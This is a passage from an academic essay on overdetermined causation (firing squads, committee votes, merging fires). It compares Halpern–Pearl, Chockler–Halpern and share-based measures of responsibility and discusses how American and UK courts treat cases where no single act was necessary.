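The third argument is a dilemma for the collectivist. If she says that neither rock individually causes anything, it is a mystery how two rocks together can break a window, since putting rocks together does not give them new powers. If she says instead that each rock causes the part of the breaking due to its own force, it is hard to see why each rock is not a cause of the breaking, since that force was enough to break the window.

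The collectivist might reply that each rock's contribution is too small to count. Schaffer finds this unprincipled. We call the straw that breaks the camel's back a cause, though it adds little to the load.

A better reply for votes is that six can pass a motion when one can't because the committee's rules give that power to six, so there is nothing mysterious about it. Schaffer limits his claim to ordinary physical objects and allows that spells and omissions might behave differently.

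The argument also has little force against the modified definition, even in the case of the squad, because the joint causes under that definition are blocking sets. Only the ten marksmen together could have prevented the death, which is compatible with each bullet being able to kill on its own.

### Nine riflemen or one firing squad

Schaffer's last argument is about language. We tend to think of nine causes when told that nine riflemen each shot the same prisoner, but of only one when told that a firing squad shot him. Since the facts are the same, one of these reactions needs explaining away, and Schaffer argues that only the individualist can do it.

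People often pick out one cause as "the" cause and ignore the rest. When the topic is the squad, it would be odd to bring up the third rifleman, the gunpowder, the ropes that held the prisoner, or the lack of a bulletproof barrier. By the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of relevance, changing the subject suggests that the speaker rejects what was just said. So we may hesitate to call the third man's shot a cause even though it was one.

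Mellor tries to explain away the intuition that each shot was a cause. He suggests that people confuse this claim with similar ones that are true, for example that each shot was sufficient for the death, or that each would have been a cause without the others. Schaffer replies that both are also true of a backup in cases of preemption, yet nobody is tempted to say that Billy's rock broke the window when another rock hit it first. Mellor also suggests that people secretly doubt that one bullet makes death certain, but Schaffer thinks we are more inclined to assume determinism than to doubt it.

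The modified definition gives the collectivist a better explanation than Mellor's. If people ordinarily use "cause" for what is strictly part of a cause, as Halpern suggests, they will say that each rifleman caused the death. They will not call Billy's throw a cause, because it is not part of one. This explanation removes the advantage that Schaffer claims for his side, though it does not prove collectivism. Schaffer also bases his claim about what people tend to think on his own intuition, not on an experiment.

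### Whether genuine overdetermination exists

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that the dispute rests on a careless description of the effect. Two rocks hit a window with more force than one and break the glass in a different pattern. That exact breaking would not have occurred without both rocks, so each rock is a but-for cause. The rocks are therefore jointly necessary, and the breaking is not overdetermined.

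This conclusion depends on treating the effect as fragile, meaning that any change in its timing or manner would make it a different event. Bernstein, in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, explains how the classification varies with this choice. On her schema, causes overdetermine an effect if they are distinct, occur, and are each sufficient to cause the effect in the way it occurs. Two rocks are joint causes of a shattering if it is fragile, but they overdetermine it if it is robust, meaning that the same event could have been a little more or less forceful.

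Schaffer rejects maximal fragility because it produces too many causes. A dog howling in the distance during a murder slightly disturbs the air around the victim, and so would count as a cause of the death. The problem is even clearer in the committee case. If the outcome is that the motion passes 9–2, each of the nine supporters is a but-for cause of it, but so are the two opponents, because the result would have been 10–1 if either had switched. Yet the votes against the motion do not help explain why it passed.

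Schaffer also objects that Bunzl considers only the actual laws of nature. Suppose two wizards cast spells at the same moment, each sufficient to turn a prince into a frog. The second spell need not add any force or make the frog any different. Bernstein gives an example in which two neurons stimulate a third, and removing either would not change whether or how the third fires. In *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014), she uses such insensitive events to argue that not every case is joint causation described in too little detail. Pernu (2018) disagrees, arguing that the events we pick out as effects are always fragile in a natural way. That is hard to maintain for votes, since under a rule that depends only on whether there are at least six votes, passing by one vote and passing by five are the same result.

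Jaegwon Kim accepted that overdetermination is possible but thought it extremely improbable. For example, two rocks could hit a window at the same instant only through a conspiracy or a remarkable coincidence. His main concern was the philosophy of mind, where he thought it incredible that every action is overdetermined, as it would be if a mental event and a brain event were each sufficient for each of our bodily movements.

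Schaffer agrees that two rocks are unlikely to hit a window at the same moment, but he denies that redundancy always needs a coincidence. When one large rock hits a window, its eastern and western halves may each be enough to break the glass, and they arrive together because they are joined. Engineers build roofs on ten columns when five would hold them up. Redundancy is not improbable in firing squads and committees either, because an officer arranges for the shots to coincide and voting procedures bring the votes together.

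Bernstein agrees that coincidence is not the real difficulty about mind and body. She imagines Billy throwing only if Suzy does, so that their throws are no coincidence. In her view, the two rocks are easy to understand because we can say what each one adds. Without one of them, the window would break with less force. Nobody can say in this sense what a mental cause adds to a physical one. The marksmen pass her test, since each adds a wound. A vote adds one to the total, but if the motion already has enough support, the vote makes no difference to whether it passes.

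### Goldman on votes that do not decide

Goldman's theory can treat each vote as an individual cause, which Schaffer's argument from processes cannot. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014) explain in *Voting and Causal Responsibility* that Goldman adopts Mackie's idea of a minimal sufficient set but counts a vote as a partial cause if it belongs to any such set. This is the NESS test applied to elections, and it makes every vote for the winner a contributory cause, even in a landslide. Goldman compares votes to forces, with votes for a candidate pushing one way and votes for an opponent pushing the other. The comparison gives each vote a direction, which a ballot's path to the tally lacks.

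The political theorist Richard Tuck also thinks that non-decisive votes can be causes, but he counts only the particular votes that settled the result. Suppose 9,999 people vote and the winner gets 6,000 votes. She needed only 4,000 to beat the 3,999 votes against her. If the officials count the ballots in some order, Tuck's view makes 4,000 of her supporters causes, so each supporter has a two-thirds chance of being one. Goldman replies that the order usually doesn't matter. In a roll-call vote in Congress, nobody's vote officially counts until everyone has voted, so the rules treat all the votes as simultaneous. Tuck's view fits the machine that stops reading ballots once it has found six in favour, while Goldman's fits the one that adds up all eleven.

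Sartorio objects that Goldman commits the fallacy of division, the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. In her example, which Ridge recounts, someone offends another person by failing to clap. Not moving her left hand is part of not clapping, but it seems wrong to say that her left hand's stillness caused the offence. Goldman, however, has a separate criterion for individual causes, so he does not simply infer that each voter was a cause because the group was. The example is better taken as a challenge to that criterion, which counts the left hand's stillness as a cause because it is enough to prevent clapping and so belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

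Other critics accept the causal claim but doubt its importance. Goldman argues that people have a reason to vote because they can earn credit for helping a good candidate win. In *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell grants that each vote contributes but questions whether this matters morally. Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine seven coastguards who receive two distress calls. Six of them can crew a large boat and save 140 people, while the seventh can take a small boat and save one. If each wants to be a cause of the larger rescue, all seven may go to the large boat and leave one person to drown. The example shows that being a cause is a poor guide to action when others are already doing enough, but it doesn't show that the seventh coastguard on the large boat contributed nothing.

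### Where the modified definition stands

The modified definition gives a fully collectivist result for the squad. Its result for the committee is also collectivist, but in a less familiar way, because the causes are overlapping groups of six rather than the whole eleven. If every part of a cause also counts as a cause, both results become individualist.

The argument from processes is the strongest objection to reading the definition literally. On that reading, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself but a marksman's shot is not, although both projectiles reach their targets. Adding a variable for each bullet's impact does not help, because all ten impacts occurred, and the prisoner still dies if we remove one shot while holding the other nine impacts fixed. The literal reading is easier to accept for votes, since no vote has its own path to the result.

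Counting each part of a joint cause as a cause answers Schaffer's argument about the firing squad, but it also lets in the unwanted causes that Sartorio describes. The child would have lived if the bystander had gone into the water and there had been no sharks. Her staying on the beach and the presence of the sharks are therefore a joint cause of the death, so on this reading her staying on the beach is itself a cause.

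The gang follower who fires because his leader does is a problem for both readings. His bullet reaches the victim by as complete a path as the leader's, yet his shot counts as neither a cause nor part of one.

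## Degrees of responsibility and blame

The original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions count a supporter's vote as a cause in both a 6–5 win and an 11–0 win, although she could have changed the result by herself only in the 6–5 win. Chockler and Halpern defined a degree of responsibility to capture this difference. They also defined a degree of blame, because people often act without knowing what others are doing.

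### Counting the changes that make an act decisive

To find an act's degree of responsibility, we take the contingencies that show it to be a cause under the original definition and pick the one that departs least from what happened. If k other variables have to change their values in that contingency, the degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

An act that is not a cause has degree 0. A but-for cause is decisive without any changes, so its degree is 1.

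In a 6–5 win, each vote in favour therefore has degree 1 and each vote against has degree 0. In an 11–0 win, five other members must switch before a given vote becomes decisive, so each vote has degree 1/6. When ten marksmen all fire live rounds, nine must hold their fire before the tenth man's shot decides whether the prisoner lives, so each shot has degree 1/10.

The same reasoning covers every threshold rule. An act is decisive when exactly t − 1 others act. In fact n − 1 others acted, so n − t of them have to change, and the degree is

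1/(n − t + 1).

The denominator of the degree of responsibility is the size of a joint cause under the modified definition, so the degree depends only on how many more people acted than the outcome required. Each voter in a 1001–0 win has degree 1/501, but a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election has degree 1, as does the only voter in a 1–0 election.

Freezing a variable at its actual value does not count as a change, which matters in cases of preemption. If we model only that the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws, each throw has degree 1/2. If we also model whose rock hit, we can freeze the fact that Billy's did not. Suzy's throw is then decisive without any changes, so it has degree 1, and Billy's has degree 0. Chockler and Halpern have some doubts about this contingency, because it requires Billy, who never misses, to throw and miss. If we exclude it, we have to suppose that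 Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2, the same as if both rocks had hit the bottle at once.

### Degrees of responsibility from joint causes

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that Chockler and Halpern's definition of responsibility assumes every cause is a single act. Their formula, applied literally to the modified definition, would give each of the eleven votes in an 11–0 win a degree of responsibility of 0, because each vote is only part of a cause.

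A natural remedy is to define an act's degree of responsibility as one divided by the size of the smallest joint cause it belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) restates Chockler and Halpern's measure this way for groups of players in a game. Under a threshold rule, the restated measure gives the same degrees as the original, because the original's denominator was already the size of a joint cause.

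The two versions give different degrees when the modified definition doesn't count a contributor as part of any cause. Jane's half dose of poison, given alongside Julie's full dose, has degree 1/2 under the original definition, because only Julie's dose has to change to make Jane's decisive. It has degree 0 in the version based on joint causes.

The obedient gang is similar. The leader's shot has degree 1 under both the original definition and the version based on joint causes, while the follower's has degree 1/2 under the first and 0 under the second. If the two men had decided independently, both shots would have had degree 1/2 under either definition. So when the follower's choice depends on the leader's, the leader's degree rises from 1/2 to 1, which seems right because he now controls two guns. It is much less clear that the follower's degree should fall to 0, as it does in the version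 based on joint causes.

### Why the degrees do not add up to one

It is tempting to read 1/6 as a one-sixth share of the responsibility, but the degrees for a single outcome can add up to more than 1:

| Case | Degree for each contributor | Sum over all contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten marksmen | 1/10 | 1 |
| Committee, 11–0 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Committee, 9–2 | 1/4 | 9/4 |
| Committee, 7–4 | 1/2 | 7/2 |
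| Committee, 6–5 | 1 | 6 |

The degrees of responsibility sum to n/(n − t + 1), which equals 1 only when t = 1, meaning a single act is enough. The squad is therefore a misleading example, because its ten degrees of 1/10 suggest that a fixed total is divided among the shooters. In the 6–5 vote, the six people in the majority each have degree 1, for a total of 6, because each could have defeated the motion alone. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

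*Graded causation and moral responsibility* argues that a theory of degrees of causation can usually satisfy a necessity criterion or a sufficiency criterion but not both, and that the choice should depend on the theory's purpose. The two criteria rank the squad's bullets and the keys to the two-key lock differently. Each bullet was enough to kill the prisoner but wasn't necessary, while each key was necessary to open the lock but wasn't enough. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a bullet 1/10 and a key 1, so it follows the necessity criterion.

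Contributions of different sizes raise another problem. In Chockler and Halpern's example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They say that each person has degree 1/2 and that the one who dumped more should arguably have a higher degree. They therefore propose weighting the variables, so that an act's degree is its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other acts that must change.

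The proposal is reasonable, but the example does not fit it. If either load had been missing, the porch would have stood, so both acts have degree 1 by Chockler and Halpern's definition. Weights make no difference, because no other act has to change. They would matter if the porch could bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then break it, so the unweighted degrees would both be 1/2, and the weighted degrees would be 9/10 and 1/10.

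### Blame, and the squad with one live bullet

When we assign a degree of responsibility, we assume that we know all the facts. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. To calculate it, we take the degree of responsibility her act would have in each situation she thought possible, multiply it by the probability she gave to that situation, and add up the results.

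Suppose that the first committee member votes in favour, thinking it equally likely that the other ten will split 5–5 and that all ten will vote in favour. Her vote has degree 1 in the first situation and 1/6 in the second, so her degree of blame is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12.

Her degree of blame is the same whether the motion passes 6–5 or 11–0, because it depends on her beliefs and not on how the others voted.

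Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame using a different firing squad from ours. Ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live ammunition, and none of the men knows which. The man who fired it has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have degree 0. But if each man thought that all ten rifles were equally likely to be the live one, each has degree of blame 1/10.

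The live shot is an ordinary but-for cause of this death, because the prisoner would have survived without it. The nine blanks contributed nothing, so the death is not overdetermined. In our squad, by contrast, all ten bullets were lethal, and each man has degree of responsibility 1/10 even when everybody knows all the facts.

It is no accident that 1/10 appears in both squads. Suppose that m of the ten rifles are live, that every man knows this number but not which rifles they are, and that everyone fires. A man's rifle is live with probability m/10, and if it is, his shot has degree of responsibility 1/m. His degree of blame is therefore

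m/10 × 1/m = 1/10,

whatever m is, from 1 to 10. The difference shows if a man learns that his own rifle is live before he fires. His degree of blame then rises to 1 if it is the only live rifle, but stays at 1/10 if all ten are.

An agent's degrees of responsibility and blame can also be at opposite extremes. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds a blank has degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0. The values are reversed for a marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullet.

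We may not want to excuse people because their beliefs were careless. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we judge by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about this well-documented danger and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if we judge by what the doctor would then have believed.

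An agent can also have a degree of blame when the modified definition does not count it as a cause. In Halpern's example, 80 kg of a chemical is enough to kill the fish in a river, and a company releases 60 kg. The company thinks its neighbour is equally likely to release nothing, 50 kg or 100 kg. If the neighbour releases nothing, the fish live. If the neighbour releases 50 kg, both releases are necessary to kill the fish, and the company's degree of responsibility is 1. If the neighbour releases 100 kg, the company's release is not even part of a cause. The company's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, even if the neighbour in fact releases 100 kg. This partly answers the complaint that the modified definition leaves out smaller contributors, but it depends on the company's uncertainty.

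### Dividing causal contribution into shares

Some measures do divide a fixed total. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, base theirs on the NESS test. On this test, an act either is or is not necessary for a particular set of acts to be sufficient, but the number of sets for which it is necessary can vary. They count the sufficient sets of actual acts that would stop being sufficient without the given act, then divide this count by the sum of the counts for everyone's acts, so the shares always add up to 1.

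In the 11–0 vote, a member's vote is necessary in this sense only for sets of exactly six votes. There are 252 such sets for each of the eleven members, so each has a share of

252/(11 × 252) = 1/11.

In the 6–5 vote, the only sufficient set contains all six votes in favour, so each supporter has a share of 1/6. Braham and van Hees object that Chockler and Halpern's number reflects how many other causes there are, not an act's share in bringing about the outcome. This is accurate, but it is a criticism only if we wanted to measure shares.

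In the causal version of their account, Baier and colleagues instead look for the smallest groups whose members could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to the same strategy. They divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for sharing out what a group achieves. If we add people to a group one at a time in random order, a person's Shapley value is the probability that her joining makes the group able to prevent the outcome.

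In the 11–0 vote, the sixth member to arrive makes the difference, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be sixth. So the value is again 1/11 each. In the 6–5 vote it is 1/6 for each supporter, because the first supporter to arrive is enough. (For a 7–4 vote, Baier and colleagues give 1/4 for each member of the majority, but seven equal values that add up to 1 must each be 1/7.)

| Case | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees | Baier and colleagues |
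|---|---|---|---|
| Ten marksmen, all live | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Committee, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Committee, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Election, 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 | 1/100 |

When n contributors have equal weight, any measure that treats them alike and sums to 1 must give each of them 1/n. The two share-based measures can therefore differ only when contributors have unequal weight. Braham and van Hees describe a committee of five that adopts a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do. All five support it.

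Eleven sufficient sets would fail without member 1's vote, namely those containing her and at most two others (1 + 4 + 6 = 11). For each of the other four members, there are three such sets, each made up of that member and two more of the four. The shares are therefore 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each of the others. Braham and van Hees count all these sets because counting only minimal sufficient sets would give member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each. It would be odd for member 1 to have the smallest share, since she can carry the proposal alone.

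To prevent the adoption, member 1 and two of the others would have had to switch. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all five members 1/3, since each belongs to a group of three that could have prevented it. The Shapley value is calculated by supposing that the members switch in a random order. Member 1's switch prevents the adoption if she is third, fourth or fifth, so she gets 3/5, and the others get 1/10 each. Baier and colleagues criticise Chockler and Halpern's measure for using only the smallest group that a person belongs to. Member 1 belongs to all six groups of three that could have prevented the adoption, while each of the others belongs to three. Ignoring this difference is a weakness of Chockler and Halpern's measure when people have unequal power, though it makes no difference in our squad or committee.

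Shapley values also depend on what people would have done if others had acted differently. In an example from Baier and colleagues, three accident victims each need a helper. Four bystanders arrive one after another, but only the first helps. If the other three would have stayed idle whatever anyone else did, each of them has a value of 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third then has a value of 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. By the same reasoning, the leader of the obedient gang has a value of 1 and the follower 0.

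Baier and colleagues do not let variables such as "Billy's rock hits" affect the degrees of responsibility they assign, because agents do not choose whether a rock misses. As a result, they hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible for the broken bottle. They compare the two with assassins who shoot at the same person without knowing about each other, and argue that the order in which the bullets arrive should not matter morally. The order may not matter for guilt, but a measure that ignores it cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

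Baier and colleagues also have a version of their account that considers what people knew. For the squad with one live bullet, it gives each man 1/10, because no group smaller than all ten could have been sure of saving the prisoner. The causal version gives the man with the live bullet a value of 1. These values match Chockler and Halpern's degrees of blame and responsibility, respectively, but Baier and colleagues reach them without assigning the men any beliefs about which rifle is live.

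All these measures depend on how we separate one act from another. Suppose three firms each release a toxin into a river, and each toxin is enough to kill the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. Then the first firm buys the third and releases both toxins. If we treat everything a firm does as one act, the two remaining firms have 1/2 each, so the second firm's share has risen although it has done nothing new. Chockler and Halpern's degrees change in the same way. Braham and van Hees avoid this result by calculating a share for each toxin and adding up each firm's shares, which gives the first firm 2/3 and the second 1/3.

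They treat quantities in the same way, by dividing them into equal units. If one firm releases two litres of a toxin, another releases half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish, dividing the releases into half-litre units gives the first firm a share of 4/5 and the second a share of 1/5. The second firm has a share even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by releasing nothing. Without this division, it would have no share.

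### What people's judgments can tell us

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". This supports the idea that people treat causation as a matter of degree. But it does not favour Chockler and Halpern's measure over the two based on shares, because all three give a voter more responsibility in a 6–5 win than in an 11–0 win.

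Comparing a 1–0 election with a 100–99 election would be a better test. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a winning voter degree 1 in both, while the share-based measures give 1 in the first and 1/100 in the second. Chockler and Halpern suspect that the voter in the larger election would feel less responsible, and mention that people often protest that they weren't the only ones who voted for a politician. If most people think this way, their judgments are closer to the share-based measures than to a measure of how decisive a vote was.

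If a candidate needs more than half the votes cast, three voters would have to switch sides to prevent either a 6–0 win or an 11–5 win. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore gives each supporter a degree of responsibility of 1/3 in both cases. Equal shares fall from 1/6 to 1/11 because the second winner has almost twice as many supporters.

### Whether extra participants dilute responsibility

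An assassin who shoots a man dead by himself has degree of responsibility 1. If nine strangers happen to fire lethal shots at the same moment, his degree falls to 1/10, and with 999 strangers it falls to 1/1,000. If these numbers measured guilt, he would be less guilty merely because strangers also fired, even though he did the same thing and the victim died in every case.

Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that some natural ways of relating people's causal contributions to their responsibility lead to a new kind of moral luck, which she calls proportionality luck. If the strangers' arrival made the assassin less responsible, he would seem to benefit from this kind of luck.

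The degree of responsibility measures how far an act was from being decisive, which is useful for purposes other than assigning guilt. Engineers use it to check computer systems. Chockler describes a system that must eventually grant every request and that responds to one request with three grants. Each grant has degree of responsibility 1/3, so the engineer knows that the system would still meet its specification if any two of the grants failed. A low degree here is a sign of redundancy, which is often good, and does not suggest that the grants did little.

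Adding participants does not always lower the degree of responsibility, either. If a committee has voted 6–5 by simple majority and a supporter and an opponent then join, the vote becomes 7–6 and each supporter still has degree 1. Support beyond what the outcome requires is what lowers the degree. The share-based measures are more open to criticism here, because they give each person less as the group grows, even when everyone in it was necessary. If two people must each turn a key to open a lock, each gets a share of 1/2, although either could have kept it shut.

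Recruiting the extra participants does not necessarily lower the recruiter's degree of responsibility either. Suppose that the assassin persuades nine friends to fire with him, and none of them would have fired otherwise. If a single variable represents his whole plan, the plan is a but-for cause with degree 1, because the victim would have lived if the assassin had neither recruited anyone nor fired. If separate variables represent the recruiting and his own shot, each has degree 1/2, because either would have been enough to kill the victim. His shot would have degree 1/10 only if the nine others had decided to fire independently of him.

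This does not resolve the case of the strangers, where the assassin's degree of blame exceeds his degree of responsibility only if he was unsure that the others would fire. When all ten fire, his degree of responsibility is 1/10. If he thought that each of the other nine had an independent 50 per cent chance of firing, his degree of blame is just under 1/5. If he was certain that they would all fire, his degree of blame is also 1/10.

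Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness using an agent's beliefs and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) derives a definition from their approach under which an agent is responsible only if they failed to minimise the probability of the outcome. An assassin who is certain that nine others will fire does not meet this condition, because holding his fire cannot reduce the probability of death. A rival definition requires instead that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. The assassin meets this condition, because under the NESS test he could have reduced that probability from 1 to 0 by not shooting. The rival condition is much more plausible for overdetermined harms, since the first would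 excuse every member of a squad if each was certain that the others would fire.

Braham and van Hees instead separate causal shares from responsibility, so someone with a small share of the cause may still bear full responsibility for the outcome. In their example, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war. A senior officer says nothing, though the soldiers would have obeyed him if he had countermanded the order. The order and the silence have equal causal shares, but Braham and van Hees hold the senior officer more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution.

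Chockler and Halpern also accept that their measure is unsuitable for some legal purposes. If Suzy and Billy break Ned's $100 bottle with simultaneous throws, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. They note that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the damage. If Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, not just the $50 that her degree might suggest.

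## Law and morality when no single act was needed

If two people carelessly start fires and either fire alone would have burned down a house, each can truthfully deny being a but-for cause. If a court accepted both denials, the owner would recover nothing, although she could have recovered everything if only one of them had been careless. Courts have mostly rejected such denials in civil cases, but they have been stricter about requiring but-for causation when a long prison sentence depends on it.

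### Fires that merge

The standard American authority is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive had started a fire in a bog beside his land in August 1918. It smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burnt his property. Large fires were also spreading through north-eastern Minnesota that day, and the railway argued that these had done the damage.

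Anderson said that the bog fire burnt his property shortly before one of the great fires arrived, which would make this a case of preemption. But the trial judge also had to cover the possibility that the fires had merged. He told the jury that the railway was liable in that case if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83.

On appeal, the railway relied on *Cook*, an earlier case from Wisconsin. It argued that it owed nothing if its fire had merged with others that nobody was responsible for and that would have destroyed the property anyway. The court refused to adopt this rule. If two railways had each started a fire, both would have been liable even though either fire was enough, so under the *Cook* rule the owner's claim would depend on who or what had started the other fire. The judges relied partly on a statute that made railways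 close to insurers against fires from their engines, but they thought an earlier decision led to the same result without it. They also doubted that the evidence showed the kind of merger the railway described, so the most famous case of an overdetermined fire in American law may not have involved one.

The structural definitions support the court on the causal question. The equation for two merging fires is an "or" whether another railway or lightning started the second fire, so the railway's fire has the same causal status in both cases.

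The phrase "substantial factor" has worked less well. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand 2019) quotes the legal scholar Dobbs's remark that it is "not so much a test as an incantation". The phrase gives juries no measure of how large a factor must be, and courts came to use it in many cases without overdetermination. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts has returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

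### Acts that suffice only in combination

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes Restatements that summarise the common law and that courts often follow. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts dropped the substantial-factor test in 2010. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule, and section 27 adds an exception for multiple sufficient causes. Under this exception, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time in the absence of the others, each counts as a factual cause. According to Sebok (2024), section 27 firmly supports the Minnesota decision.

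The words "at the same time" help exclude backups. Billy's rock would have broken the window a moment later than Suzy's did, so his throw does not qualify.

Section 27 resembles the original Halpern–Pearl definition, except that it allows only one contingency, in which all the other contributors refrain. This test identifies each member of the firing squad as a cause, but not each member of the committee, because if ten of the eleven members vote against a motion that needs six votes, it fails whatever the eleventh does.

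A comment on section 27 deals with this second kind of case by looking at sets of acts. In its example, three people independently and carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and the car goes over. None of them could have moved it alone, but any two could have. The comment counts each of the three as a factual cause. This reasoning is close to the NESS test, since each person is a necessary part of some pair that is sufficient to move the car. The original definition also gives this result if we suppose that just one of the other two did not lean on the car.

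Weigand objects that this idea of causal sets may lead courts to find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause of the harm nor sufficient for it. The conduct of each of the three people who leaned on the car fits that description. But if only two had leaned on it, each would have been a but-for cause, and both would have been liable. Under Weigand's stricter approach, adding a third careless person would therefore free the first two from liability without making the third liable.

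### A drug that contributed to a death

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a criminal law that sets a 20-year minimum sentence for a drug dealer if death "results from" use of the drug. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that also involved oxycodone and other drugs. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death. Neither could say whether he would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received the 20-year sentence.

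The Supreme Court reversed this part of the conviction. Justice Scalia reasoned that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. In his baseball example, the first batter hits a home run. If his team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but if it wins 5–2, people would be surprised to read that the victory resulted from that home run.

The modified definition gives a similar answer about the game. Suppose the runs are separate events that don't affect one another. The team needed three runs to beat an opponent with two, and it scored five, so any three of its runs are a joint cause of the victory. The home run is not a cause by itself, but it is part of several joint causes. Scalia likewise allowed that such a home run could play a "nonessential contributing role", and denied only that the statute covers such contributions.

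The government had asked for a broader rule, under which a drug is a cause if it contributes to a combined force that is a but-for cause of the death. The court compared this to a proposal in a leading treatise on tort law to treat each person's conduct as a cause if their combined conduct is a but-for cause and the but-for test would absolve each of them separately.

This is very nearly a definition of a joint cause, but without the minimality clause. If two people's fires merge and a third person lights a candle in another town, the combined conduct of all three is a but-for cause of the damage, though no one's conduct is a but-for cause by itself. The treatise requires the conduct to be suitably "related" to the event, which presumably excludes the candle, but a minimality clause would exclude it without so vague a word. The court rejected the government's version for other reasons. Congress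 had not written "contributes to", and courts must resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges also wondered how much of a contribution would be enough.

*Burrage* does not settle how the law treats a true firing squad. The court expressly neither accepted nor rejected a special rule for causes that are each sufficient, because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. The evidence also did not establish that his death was overdetermined. If any three of the four drugs that one expert listed would have killed him, then any two of them were a joint cause, including the heroin and any one of the others. If he would have lived without the heroin, it was a but-for cause, and the prosecution failed to prove it. Either way, Burrage remained guilty of selling the heroin.

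### Twenty people and a bus

In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court went further than the American court on cases in which no single act was sufficient. Many businesses had insurance against losses from a notifiable disease occurring near their premises, typically within 25 miles. When the government restricted trade in response to COVID-19, the insurers argued that it would have imposed the same restrictions even without the cases near any particular business.

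The majority agreed with the insurers that the policies covered only cases inside the radius, and that each person's illness was a separate occurrence. But it held that all the cases up to the date of a restriction were equally effective causes of it. A business therefore only had to show that at least one case had occurred within the radius by that date.

The judges used an example to explain why the but-for test is sometimes inadequate. *The law of causation* traces the example to a 2013 article by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when only thirteen or fourteen are needed. No single push is necessary or sufficient, but it still seems right to call each person's involvement a cause of the loss.

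Suppose that fourteen were needed. By the formula for threshold rules, every joint cause under the modified definition then has

20 − 14 + 1 = 7

members, and any seven of the twenty make one up. There are 77,520 such groups, and each person belongs to 27,132 of them. A minimal sufficient set, by contrast, has fourteen members. Each person's degree of responsibility is 1/7.

If thirteen were enough, the joint causes would have eight members and the degree would fall to 1/8. Every pusher is part of a joint cause either way, so a court can decide who was involved without choosing between these figures.

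| Case | Acted | Needed | Acts in each joint cause | Legal treatment of each act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two merging fires | 2 | 1 | 2 | Cause under section 27 |
| Three people leaning on a car | 3 | 2 | 2 | Cause under the comment on section 27 |
| Twenty people pushing a bus | 20 | 14 | 7 | Cause, according to the UK Supreme Court |
| Runs in a 5–2 win | 5 | 3 | 3 | Not enough for "results from", according to the U.S. Supreme Court |

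The British judges' reasoning fits the older definitions, which count each push as a cause by itself. It fits the modified definition only if we count parts of causes as causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would have acted on as few as 1,000 known cases and actually knew of 10,000. The joint causes of its decision are then groups of 9,001 cases. If only three cases were near a restaurant and covered by its insurance, no joint cause would consist entirely of insured cases. On a literal reading of the modified definition, the insured cases would not be a cause of the closure, and the insurer would owe nothing.

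The insurers also proposed comparing the number of cases inside and outside the radius to see which group was dominant. The outside group almost always would have been. The court rejected this approach as unworkable and unreasonable. Under it, the insurer of a business in Leeds could have relied on the cases in Bristol and the insurer of a business in Bristol on those in Leeds, so neither would have had to pay.

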